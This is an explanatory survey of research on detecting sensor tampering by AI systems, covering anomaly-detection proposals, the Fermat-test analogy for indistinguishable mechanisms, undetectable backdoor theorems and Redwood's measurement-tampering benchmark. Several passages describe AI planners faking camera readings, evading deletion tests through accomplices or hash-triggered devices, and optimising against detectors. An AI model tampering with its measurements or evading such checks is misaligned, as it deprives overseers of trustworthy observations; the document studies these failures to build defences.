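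False alarms matter less if the world changes slowly. Xu distinguishes cases that come from the same distribution as the trusted set from cases that don't. For the first group, an overseer can flag every mechanism missing from the trusted set, inspect it, and add it to the approved list if it is harmless. With a million trusted cases, Xu expects a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

This is right for any single mechanism. If a mechanism occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that none of *n* trusted cases uses it and the next case does is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which never exceeds about 0.37/*n*. But these chances add up across many rare mechanisms. If there are a million equally common mechanisms, about 37 per cent of them will not appear in a million trusted cases, and the next honest case will raise an alarm with that probability. The approved list therefore works only if the predictor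 handles most situations with a fairly small number of mechanisms.

A restricted system could still be valuable. Christiano points out that an AI system might carry out plans that no human could understand, as long as the mechanism behind the footage stayed the same. Leaving the planning out of the check could allow more of these plans. Filan asked about an AI system that had defended the diamond only with walls, but now has to win a game of chess before a devil will spare the diamond. Xu answered that the overseer needs the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't care how it came to be safe.

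### The common cause of two sensors

That distinction requires a way to identify the diamond's safety as a separate step between the plan and the footage. According to Christiano, a single sensor isn't enough because "the normal reason for this reading" covers the whole chain of causes. Adding a second sensor can pick out a particular link, because the two sensors' causal histories meet somewhere. If a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both give the expected readings, their histories normally meet at "the diamond is safe".

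Xu explained the idea to Filan with simple numbers. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, and each of the two sensors reports a diamond in half of them. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond in 25 per cent of cases. Instead, both do so in 50 per cent, because their reports have a common cause.

Now suppose each sensor also has a fault, independent of the other's, that makes it report a missing diamond as present once in 1,000 times. When the diamond is missing, both faults occur together one time in a million, so they account for only about one in a million of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond. An explanation that covers 99.9 per cent of the sensors' agreement can therefore leave out the double fault.

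The test considers explanations that cover at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set and also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new plan. From these, it picks the one that does least to explain why the two readings look good *together* on the new plan. If even this one explains the agreement, the plan passes.

A plan might stop a thief by an entirely new method. To explain either the camera's reading or the plate's, the explanation has to include the new defence and the diamond's safety. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to agreement between the sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all the agreement on the trusted set. It therefore explains why both readings look good, so the plan passes, although the original rule would have flagged it.

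If a robber fakes both readings, the explanation can include one way of tampering with the camera and another way of tampering with the plate, but omit the link between them because that link hardly mattered on the trusted set. The explanation then doesn't account for why the two readings agree, so the test flags the plan.

In Xu's example, a planner can pull five levers, each costing a dollar. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth turns on one sensor, and the fifth turns on the other. None of the levers appears in the trusted set. A planner that minimizes the cost of getting good readings pulls the last two, for two dollars. The common-cause test rejects that plan and accepts the three-dollar plan that builds the wall.

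Filan objected that faked readings can also have a common cause, since a capable AI system may have wanted both sensors to look good. Xu replied that the explanation has to be more detailed than that, because the system still has to manipulate each sensor. But he called this area confusing, and thought the problem was simpler for a model that only predicts than for one that also chooses actions.

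A replica with the right weight poses a similar problem. If the only sensors are a camera and a plate, the predictor's computations might converge on "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond is on the plate", which is also true when the replica is there. More kinds of sensor would narrow this description, but the test can pick out the diamond only if the predictor represents it separately from its imitations.

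If someone adds a sixth camera to a vault with five, Xu expects the system to ignore it, because the test defines safety by the first five. People would have to collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth camera, perhaps using the old cameras to check it. Xu thinks gradual upgrades should work, but hasn't examined this closely.

Roger and colleagues describe how the test might work inside a predictor, using an imaginary robot, Rob, who understands how the predictor works on the trusted set but knows nothing else about the vault. Rob reads the computation behind the forecast for one measurement and must deduce what the predictor will forecast for the others. For a real positive, he recognises where the predictor computes that the diamond is present, and concludes that the other measurements will probably look good too. For a fake positive, he finds that the first forecast was computed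 in an unfamiliar way, so he can't tell what the others will be.

This check works only if the predictor first answers a question like "is the diamond still in the vault?" and then uses the answer to predict every measurement. It must also use the same computation on untrusted cases. Roger and colleagues are not sure the idea is coherent without further assumptions. They built one detector based on it and another based on the fragility of tampering, with mixed results.

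### Half-finished fakes

Honest plans and tampering also tend to fail differently, because failed tampering can leave evidence of wrongdoing and a failed honest plan usually doesn't. If the vault locks only one of two doors, the thief comes in through the other, and every camera shows an empty pedestal. If someone loops the footage from only one of two cameras, that camera still shows the diamond after the theft, but the other doesn't. Roger and colleagues count this as one of two structural differences that might make tampering easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general.

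According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer by 2025 to false alarms on new defences relied on this fragility. The overseer deletes some steps from a plan, asks the predictor what the cameras would show, and repeats this with other deletions. If the cameras would contradict each other under any shortened plan, the overseer treats the original as tampering. Perfect tampering makes the complete plan's footage useless as evidence, but the tamperer has no control over the footage that would result if half the plan were missing.

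Here is how the test handles four plans.

| Plan | Footage if the vault carries out every step | Footage if some steps are missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock both doors | Both cameras show the diamond | Both show an empty pedestal | Passes |
| Let a thief in and loop both cameras | Both show the diamond | One shows the diamond, the other an empty pedestal | Flagged |
| Let a thief in and hire someone to loop both cameras | Both show the diamond | Both show an empty pedestal | Passes, wrongly |
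| Guard the diamond and both cameras from a robber who fakes footage | Both show the diamond | One shows the diamond, the other an empty pedestal | Flagged, wrongly |

Matolcsi objects that the tampering could be delegated to a hired accomplice or to another AI system that the first one builds. Delegation is a single step, so deleting it from the plan leaves no half-finished fake. One possible answer is to delete parts of the explanation instead. The explanation for the good footage should include "the accomplice loops the first camera" and "the accomplice loops the second camera", and dropping one of these would expose the contradiction.

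Matolcsi doubts that anyone knows how to check whether a prediction was reached for the normal reason. People often use other agents' goals and competence to explain what those agents achieve, as when a shopper expects full shelves because the staff are good at their jobs. "The accomplice is competent and wants the footage to look good" is an explanation of this kind, and it has no separate part for each camera. An honest plan's explanation also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the forecast contradictory.

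In the last row of the table, the check raises a false alarm about the sort of work the owner wants. If the robber would tamper with any unguarded camera, removing part of the defence leaves one accurate camera feed and one fake. Roger and colleagues describe the same limitation. Evidence of tampering was possible both when the AI system protected the sensors and when somebody successfully faked them, so checking for that possibility cannot distinguish the two cases. Matolcsi reports that ARC recognised the weakness and had no solution. He considers it fairly serious, but worries more that nobody knows how to implement the proposal at all.

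He is less worried about how much computation the search would take. A plan with 1,000 steps has about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets, too many for any computer to forecast, but most of them don't need checking. Suppose looping each of two cameras requires ten steps, all of them essential. Deleting any one of those twenty steps breaks one loop and leaves the other intact, so 1,000 forecasts, each with a different step missing, are certain to expose the fake. Deleting each step with a probability of one half would be far less efficient, because only about one shortened plan in 500 would show a contradiction. A tamperer could defeat single deletions by giving each loop a backup, and the overseer would then have to try deleting pairs of steps, of which there are nearly half a million.

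Some tampering plans either work completely or result in no tampering. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers the related idea of recognising hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. Its counterexample is an AI system that computes a hash, a short code, from its next 50,000 actions, then installs a device that cuts power to its motors unless its actions match the code. Any change to the plan, including deleting a step, would trigger the device and prevent the tampering, so the cameras would show that the diamond was gone. A less contrived plan could also be brittle if a small change at step 17 affected which actions were possible at step 140.

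A tamperer could use either the hash or the accomplice to evade the test on purpose. A planner that only searches for good-looking footage would not particularly favour either one. But if developers also rejected every plan that fails the test, the search would favour whatever tampering the test misses.

### What the check assumes

All versions of the proposal need a clean and varied trusted set, a workable definition of "explanation", and separate internal routes for guarding and tampering.

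The more varied the set of examples, the harder it is to keep it clean. Developers could stage thefts to bring the share of stopped thefts closer to 0.0999 than 0.0005, but the more capable the system that stops them, the harder it is to be sure that it never fakes the footage. Xu, who was unsure of the details, suggested to Filan that developers start with an untrained system, whose actions are too incoherent to hack every sensor. They could then check whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason when a trained system is in charge. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect a set that is diverse enough and still free of misbehaviour.

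The main obstacle has been defining "explanation". In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted about a third of its research to formalising heuristic arguments, and work on the common-cause test had to wait for the result. ARC thought the test looked plausible for simple explanations that track averages, variances and correlations from layer to layer of a network.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of its researchers, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda that is mostly on hold. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. The researcher cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. If it worked, it might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one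 that looks good because someone hacked the cameras.

ARC now concentrates on how to explain networks at all. One of its best results is an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Averaged over random choices of weights, the algorithm is more efficient than running the network on sample inputs. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure, and ARC acknowledges in its overview that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It calls continued failure on such problems a potential "huge red flag". Because someone could in principle scramble a finished network beyond analysis, ARC plans to record structure as training adds it.

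An explanation also has to accept some facts without explaining them. Matolcsi points out that a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of what happened in the world, and nothing inside the model explains it further. But an explanation that also accepts "the footage looks good when this system runs the vault" as a brute fact is useless for detecting tampering. ARC's answer in 2026 is to learn facts about the world from samples but never to judge the model from samples. Nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, whereas training has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them.

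Xu told Filan in 2023 that most likely none of this would work. But if the basic ideas were right, he expected the method to handle new situations as well as familiar ones. Experimental results are only somewhat encouraging, since *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports high discrimination on only some tasks.

Finally, a good explanation helps only if the predictor computes its forecasts differently for plans where the diamond is guarded and plans where it is stolen. If a network maps both kinds of plan straight to "diamond visible", as Network B does in the toy vault, the check has no difference to detect. ARC has also asked whether anyone can always tell the computations apart in a feasible amount of time, even when they differ.

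## Whether two different mechanisms can always be told apart

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* uses the term *mechanism distinction* for the hope of detecting sensor tampering by the abnormal mechanism that produces a good-looking report. In the worst case, this requires the strong assumption that whenever a model can produce the same output by two different mechanisms, some feasible procedure can tell which one it used. Paul Christiano explained for ARC in late 2022 why this assumption might be false. His best example comes from number theory.

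### A test that a few composite numbers pass

The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime without looking for factors. It computes *a*ⁿ for some smaller number *a* and finds the remainder after division by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. If *n* is composite, the remainder is usually something else, and testing a second *a* catches most of the exceptions. Repeated squaring makes the test fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

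Carmichael numbers are composite but pass the Fermat test for every *a* that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. For any prime *p*, raising a number to the power *p* − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*, unless *p* divides the number. For the three prime factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So if *a* shares no factor with 561, *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561. This means 561 passes the same test as a prime, but through a coincidence among its factors rather than by being prime.

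Here are the last steps of the squaring for *a* = 2, next to those for 569, a nearby prime.

| Number | Powers of 2 | Remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 561 (composite) | 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰, 2²⁸⁰, 2⁵⁶⁰ | 263, 166, 67, 1, 1 |
| 569 (prime) | 2⁷¹, 2¹⁴², 2²⁸⁴, 2⁵⁶⁸ | 86, 568, 1, 1 |

Multiplying the final 1 by 2 gives 2 in both rows, so both numbers pass. The rows differ in the value just before the first 1. For the prime, this value is 568, which equals −1 modulo that prime. For 561, it is 67, which is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561. *Carmichael Numbers* explains that the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1, so 561 must be composite. 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 because 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 = 8 × 561. If 561 were prime, it would have to divide 66 or 68, and it divides neither.

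The computation therefore contains evidence that 561 is composite, even though its output does not show it. To someone who doesn't know which comparison to make, 67 looks like just another remainder, like 263 or 86. That extra comparison is the core of the Rabin-Miller test, and for all but 10 of the 560 possible values of *a*, it shows that 561 is composite.

Carmichael numbers are rare enough that a casual user of the Fermat test might never meet one. There are 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. Searching for numbers with some further property can change those odds completely. Suppose someone wants a prime of the form

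1296*k*³ + 396*k*² + 36*k* + 1

and accepts any number that passes the Fermat test for every *a*. The formula equals (6*k* + 1)(12*k* + 1)(18*k* + 1), so every number they accept is a fake. The first is 1729 = 7 × 13 × 19.

In the vault example, the number corresponds to a plan, passing the test corresponds to a forecast of good-looking footage, and being prime corresponds to the diamond being safe. If few honest plans satisfy the planner's other constraints and many tampering plans do, the search may return mostly tampering plans. Christiano found this situation extremely weird. The predictor would in some sense not "know" whether the diamond was safe, and no amount of encouraging it to be honest would reveal the answer.

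### How far the analogy goes

The two mechanisms in the primality example can be told apart, because good tests exist. Besides Rabin-Miller, ARC describes a randomised version of the AKS test, which treats *X* as an unknown and checks whether (*a* + *X*)ⁿ equals *a* + *X*ⁿ when each coefficient is replaced by its remainder after division by *n*. The middle terms all vanish if *n* is prime, but some remain if *n* is 561. For example, with *a* = 1, the coefficient of *X*³ is 29,269,240, which is not a multiple of 561. Writing out all the terms would take far too long for a large number, so the test sets *X*ʳ = 1 for some small *r* to keep the expression short.

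The example is more worrying as a case where the check exists but is hard to find. People knew the Fermat test long before these better tests, which date from the 1970s or later. Both resemble the Fermat test, but there is no obvious way to derive either from it automatically. A good mathematician, human or artificial, might do so by thinking about primes, but Christiano wanted a general method that uses no facts about numbers. Ideally, a short hint such as "randomise these parts" would specify the stronger test and take fewer parameters than the Fermat test. Learning the hint might then be no harder than learning the original test. He thought such a hint was plausible, particularly for AKS, but he didn't have one.

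It is also unclear whether the Fermat test has two mechanisms at all. It runs the same squaring steps on 561 as on 569, and only the reason those steps end at 1 differs. Whether that difference makes them two mechanisms depends on how "mechanism" is defined, and nobody has supplied a definition. Primality may be unusually opaque, since "is prime" is more like a raw fact than a process with parts. A theft behind a screen has a thief, a screen and an order of events, and a predictor that tracks them gives an overseer more to look for.

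### The conjecture and what depends on it

ARC's preferred plan at the time was to show that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently. In late 2022, Christiano guessed there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of this claim was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That was high enough for him to keep the question a priority.

He knew of no function with two clearly different routes to the same output and no known efficient way to distinguish them, which supports the conjecture. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without being detectable. But some cases in mathematics come close to being counterexamples. For example, calculating a determinant can show that a group of workers and jobs can be fully paired off, without finding the pairing. A claim about all circuits would also have consequences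 throughout mathematics, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody can say exactly what would count as one.

If the conjecture is false in the relevant cases, the problem extends beyond mechanistic anomaly detection. A reporter trained to answer questions about the diamond needs a procedure that recognises tampering. If no efficient procedure exists, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains a network) can't find one, however well the loss rewards honesty. Interpretability, the study of what a network's internals compute, wouldn't give the overseer a usable check either, no matter how much it revealed.

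This argument is convincing if no efficient check exists. It is weaker if a check exists but training doesn't find it, as in the primality example. Someone who studied the Fermat test closely could discover the significance of 67, and ARC accepts that interpretability can help when no loss function leads training to the check. Christiano thought that even in fairly pessimistic cases these problems might remain solvable for a long time, perhaps until systems are well beyond human ability.

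ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a testable version of a related belief, that very surprising behaviour in a circuit always has an explanation. It considers reversible circuits, which map every string of 3*n* bits to a different string of 3*n* bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. If a circuit shuffled the strings at random, the probability of this would be about e^(−2ⁿ), or one in 80 trillion for *n* = 5. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

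The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts every circuit with the property when given the right, reasonably short piece of advice, and rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever advice it is given. Replacing 99 with 100 would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC writes that a refutation might lead it to change research direction. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) extends the question to neural networks.

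A proof would show that a circuit's overall behaviour has a checkable explanation, but it would not show how to decide which of two explanations applies to a particular input. ARC has focused since 2025 on doing better than random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptographers have proved theorems about backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and normally on almost all others. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

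Their first construction works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The firm adds a program that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, this program determines the output. Without the secret signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the code.

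This is less of a problem for an overseer who has the triggered input. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check in the code, and anyone can run it on a given input and see whether it controls the output. The two routes are easy to tell apart once someone has an example of each.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read every weight. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose units compute cosines of randomly weighted sums of the inputs. An honest trainer draws the random weights from a Gaussian distribution, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a secret direction built in. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine and reverses the network's verdict. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions)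 that underlie much of modern cryptography. Apart from how it draws these weights, the firm can run exactly the algorithm the bank specified, on the data the bank specified.

Practical networks have many layers, usually all trained, so the proof does not cover them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says that later work covers arbitrary networks by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, but that this remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also addresses modern networks, and says that the 2022 work left the general case open for detectors that can read the weights.

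*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs deep networks whose weights have nearly the same distribution, in total variation distance, with and without a backdoor. The earlier bound on observation-only detectors therefore also applies to detectors that inspect the weights, even if they have unlimited computing power.

All these results concern whether a model contains a backdoor. The overseer of the vault has a different question, because they already have the suspicious plan to examine. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an overseer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, but only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

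### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the overseer's question as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger *x*\* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces *f* with *f*\*, which must give a different answer on *x*\* but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, can read the function's full description, and must say which pair it received.

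If the defender has unlimited computing power, its success depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times *d*ε, or a half if that is larger. The defender achieves this by repeatedly drawing modest samples of the function's answers, using each sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and taking a majority vote. Most samples miss the few places where *f*\* differs from *f*, so the vote approximates the original function. If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5 per cent of the time.

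Defenders with limited time can do the same for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that for general circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. The attacker takes a program with random-looking answers, changes its answer on the trigger alone, and scrambles the result.

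This is the closest thing here to a proof that two mechanisms can be impossible to tell apart in practice. Comparing the input with *x*\* would quickly distinguish them, but the defender can't extract *x*\* from the scrambled program. A workable version of ARC's conjecture therefore has to give the overseer some help, such as information about how the network came to be.

Defenders may have the help they need to tell the mechanisms apart. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although it could produce networks that are hard to interpret in a looser sense. Developers can also keep the whole training history, which may help because, in the construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger.

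Some classes of function can be defended with much less computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives an answer when it reaches a leaf. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and a backdoor may change at most one answer in 2⁶⁰. An ordinary input has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 or more tests. The trigger almost always goes through that many, because a leaf reached after fewer tests would cover too many inputs. The defender only has to count the tests and flag inputs with long paths. Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic*, because it uses how the function reached its answer rather than its answers on other inputs.

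An example by Thomas Read shows why the same idea is harder to apply elsewhere. He wrote a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet on random data every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. An overseer who checked one gate at a time for unusual activity would find nothing. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that switches on for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, where *n* is the number of input bits. This suggests that detectors for trained networks may need to look at combinations of activations.

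The positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could be interchangeable, and defence would be impossible. Tampering in the vault isn't guaranteed to be random in this way, because a planner selects the plan for its good forecast. Theorems about random triggers therefore don't automatically carry over.

### If the distinction can't be found

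One fallback is to harden the sensors until tampering is more difficult than guarding the diamond. Control theory helps assess this approach. Two other fallbacks in ARC's 2022 discussion rely on what the AI system must do to tamper.

The first is the earlier idea of sensors that nobody could fool by accident. A planner that tests random action sequences would then almost never find one that fakes the sensor readings, even if its predictor can't distinguish fake readings from real ones. Tampering would become likely only if something proposed it more often than chance. The hope is that this proposer has to distinguish tampering from honest work, even though the predictor doesn't.

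Christiano saw this last step as the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the two routes, a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing them either. The cubic formula above is somewhat like such a proposer, since it produces Carmichael numbers but its expanded form does not show their factors. It is not a true counterexample, because a computer can factor the polynomial quickly, and Christiano noted that the primality example does not easily extend to proposers.

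Even if a planner delegated the job to another agent, that agent would have to tamper deliberately, so it might still contain evidence of the difference.

The other fallback is to require that the AI system "knows what's going on". Researchers would need a formal definition of knowledge, a method that detects any tampering the system knows about, and evidence that the system understands its situation well enough for the method to work. They might show that a predictor with a detailed mechanical model of the room cannot be in the same situation as the Fermat test, then check that their predictor has such a model. Or they could measure how hard it is to get the system to answer honestly about the room, and treat a rise in difficulty as a warning.

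Christiano cautioned against using the word "know" to define the problem away. A system that does not know it is tampering might not count as deceptive, but it could still carry out competent plans that disempower people.

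## Experiments on models that predict or produce misleading results

Since 2023, researchers have built models that predict or produce misleading results and have tried to detect the misleading cases from the models' internals. These experiments can show whether trained networks contain evidence of tampering that a detector can use. But an experiment tests the claim about perfect tampering only if its tampered cases match its honest ones in everything the overseer sees. For example, a probe may identify every case in which a hidden trigger makes a model insult its users, but this doesn't test the claim because anyone could identify those cases by reading the replies.

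To check what a detector relies on, we can compare its AUROC with the highest AUROC possible from the observation alone. If that maximum is 0.5, anything higher must come from something else the detector reads, such as the action sequence or the internal activations.

### Four datasets with matching measurements

The 2023 benchmark by Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, passes this check by design, because it scores detectors only on cases where every measurement is positive. The detectors also have access to a language model that reads the program or story behind the measurements and predicts their values.

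A fake observation can easily match a real one because the benchmark keeps so little of what the vault programs print. They print a full description of the vault, but the benchmark records only whether it contains the word "Diamond". A fake description could differ from a real one in other ways that a person reading the printout would notice. The benchmark tests whether a model's internals help once the observation is useless, but it gives little idea of how hard it would be to fake a richer observation.

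It has four datasets.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | What happens in a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | A program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | The diamond is gone, but all three checks come out positive |
| Stories | An AI system's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The system misses the target but fools the auditor |
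| Text properties | A text and a list of edits, each with a condition | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The last condition is false, but other edits add all three properties |
| Function correctness | A problem, some tests and a program | The results of 5 to 10 tests | The program is wrong but passes every test |

Each diamond training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones: 2,000 fake positives, 8,000 real positives, 7,000 with only negative measurements and 3,000 with mixed measurements. Roger and colleagues made eight versions, each without a random quarter of the harder templates. They raised the share of fake positives in the scoring data to 40 per cent to measure performance on them more precisely.

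The scoring data also excludes programs where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. These programs make up about half of the generated data. Excluding them makes the test easier than monitoring a real vault, where a system might both protect the diamond and tamper with a sensor.

The stories dataset is much smaller. Its 675 test stories include only about 88 fake positives and 108 real ones, so its results are noisier. It also relies on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write the stories, predict what the auditor would find and decide whether the money is really there.

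Function correctness comes closest to a problem that developers already have, but nobody tampers with the tests. The programs are wrong in ways that the tests miss. The number of tests also varies, and a wrong program is more likely to pass five tests than ten, so the number might hint slightly at whether a program is correct even when every test passes. Text properties has no tamperer either, and Roger and colleagues call it very artificial and convoluted.

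### Training detectors without labelled tampering

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. These models ranged from 350 million parameters for the diamonds dataset to 7 billion for the text properties dataset. Most of the detectors are linear probes on the model's activations at the end of the text, where it predicts whether all the measurements will be positive. No detector is trained on the true outcomes of untrusted cases.

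The simplest probe is trained only on trusted cases. As in the toy vault, these cases are ambiguous, because "the diamond is there" and "the measurements look good" fit their labels equally well.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses the 3,000 programs with mixed measurements, which suggest half-finished tampering. A probe learns to tell these programs from the trusted ones, and is then used on programs where every measurement is positive. This works if successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model.

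*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, although four-fifths of the untrusted positives are real. It can still detect fake positives if they are less familiar to the model than real ones, because the probe will then rate them as more likely to be untrusted.

*Probing after concept erasure* removes the information that misleads the simplest probe. It finds the average activations of untrusted cases where all measurements are positive, subtracts the average for the other untrusted cases, and calls the difference *d*. It then replaces each list of activations *h* with

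*h* − (*h* · *n*)*n*, where *n* = *d*/‖*d*‖.

This removes the part of *h* that points along *d*. A new probe then learns from the trusted cases.

A toy example shows how this can help. Suppose the model has only two activations, one for "measurements look good" and one for "diamond present". Real positives are at (1, 1), fake positives at (1, 0) and open thefts at (0, 0). If 80 per cent of the untrusted positives are real, *d* is (1, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves one dimension, with real positives at 0.16, open thefts at 0 and fake positives at −0.62. A probe trained on trusted cases learns that higher values mean safety, so it ranks real positives above fake ones.

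If 98 per cent of the untrusted positives were real, the number for real positives would fall to 0.014. A little noise would then hide the difference between trusted positives and trusted thefts, leaving the probe almost nothing to learn from. This may be why Roger and colleagues found that concept erasure beat the other probes when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model. The model still learns to predict each measurement on all the data, but its training to predict "all measurements are positive" leaves out the untrusted cases where that is true. The hope is that the model has one internal feature for the diamond and separate ones for each way of faking a measurement, so that nothing in the remaining data connects the fakes to the overall prediction.

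The method reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the diamonds, but probably for a reason other than the proposed explanation. Fine-tuning the overall prediction on only the remaining cases, without the extra step that the explanation depends on, gave 0.90. Those cases include the programs with mixed measurements, labelled as negatives, so the model may have learned to give lower predictions when there are signs of tampering.

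### How well the detectors work

On the diamonds, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93 and dirtiness probing reached 0.91. Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true outcomes to estimate the best result to expect. They are inconsistent about how close the techniques come to this ceiling. In the results section they write that none comes close, but in the summary table they list four as nearly matching it, and the discussion agrees with the table.

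An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the best detector falls at most 0.07 short of the ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained with true labels. That gap is small compared with the detector's improvement over guessing. But if the ceiling is almost 1, the detector misranks seven pairs in a hundred and the probe almost none, which is a large difference for an overseer who cannot tolerate mistakes. The ceiling also depends on training choices, since the probe did better at a learning rate 16 times the usual one. Whether the gap is considered small or large, the model's activations contain a lot of usable evidence, and a detector can find much of it without any labelled fake positives.

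An overseer also needs a threshold for separating real positives from fake ones. Roger and colleagues fitted two Gaussian curves to the unlabelled scores, treated the lower curve as the fake positives, and set the threshold to miss 5 per cent of them. The evidence probe missed 3.8 per cent and the dirtiness probe 3.5 per cent. A threshold that catches that many fakes can also flag many real positives. If real and fake scores followed Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that missed 3.8 per cent of fakes would flag about 38 per cent of real positives.

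In further tests on the diamonds, the detectors worked about as well on programs built from templates absent from training, so they had not merely memorised the templates. But they also worked about as well when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. The model may therefore rely more on general patterns in the generated programs than on an understanding of what the code does.

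Results were weaker on the other datasets. On the stories, the probe trained on true labels was almost perfect, and the probe for evidence of tampering came second with a much lower score. The simplest probe scored clearly below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake positives as more genuine than real ones. On text properties, the evidence probe beat the simple baselines by a useful margin but again scored far below the probe trained on true labels.

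On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. The model predicted the measurements poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests, compared with 0.97 on the diamonds. It may also never compute whether a program is correct. It could predict a test by checking for errors only in the lines that the test runs, and a probe would then have no "this program is correct" feature to find. Such a model would be a realistic version of Network B in the toy vault.

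None of the tampering in these datasets was selected to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues wrote the templates and prompts in advance, so no planner searched for programs that the detectors would miss. Such a search could make a good detector fail. If a detector misses 3.8 per cent of tampering plans and a planner tries 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 98 per cent.

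Optimisation would also make mixed measurements rarer, because rewarding a system for good results discourages faking only some of the measurements. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce partial tampering by hand, or that developers could reward a copy of the model for producing it in a safer environment.

### Later uses of the benchmark

*Weak-to-strong generalization* is OpenAI researchers' term for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model will do better than those labels. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* treats the benchmark as a case of this problem, with the measurements as the weak labels. Unlike ordinary labelling mistakes, the measurements' errors all favour the tamperer, since the main worry is that tampering would earn a higher reward than honest work.

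Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address the ambiguity in the trusted set by training several classifiers that all fit the trusted labels but disagree about some of the unlabelled cases. In the vault, one classifier might learn "the diamond is there" and another "the measurements look good".

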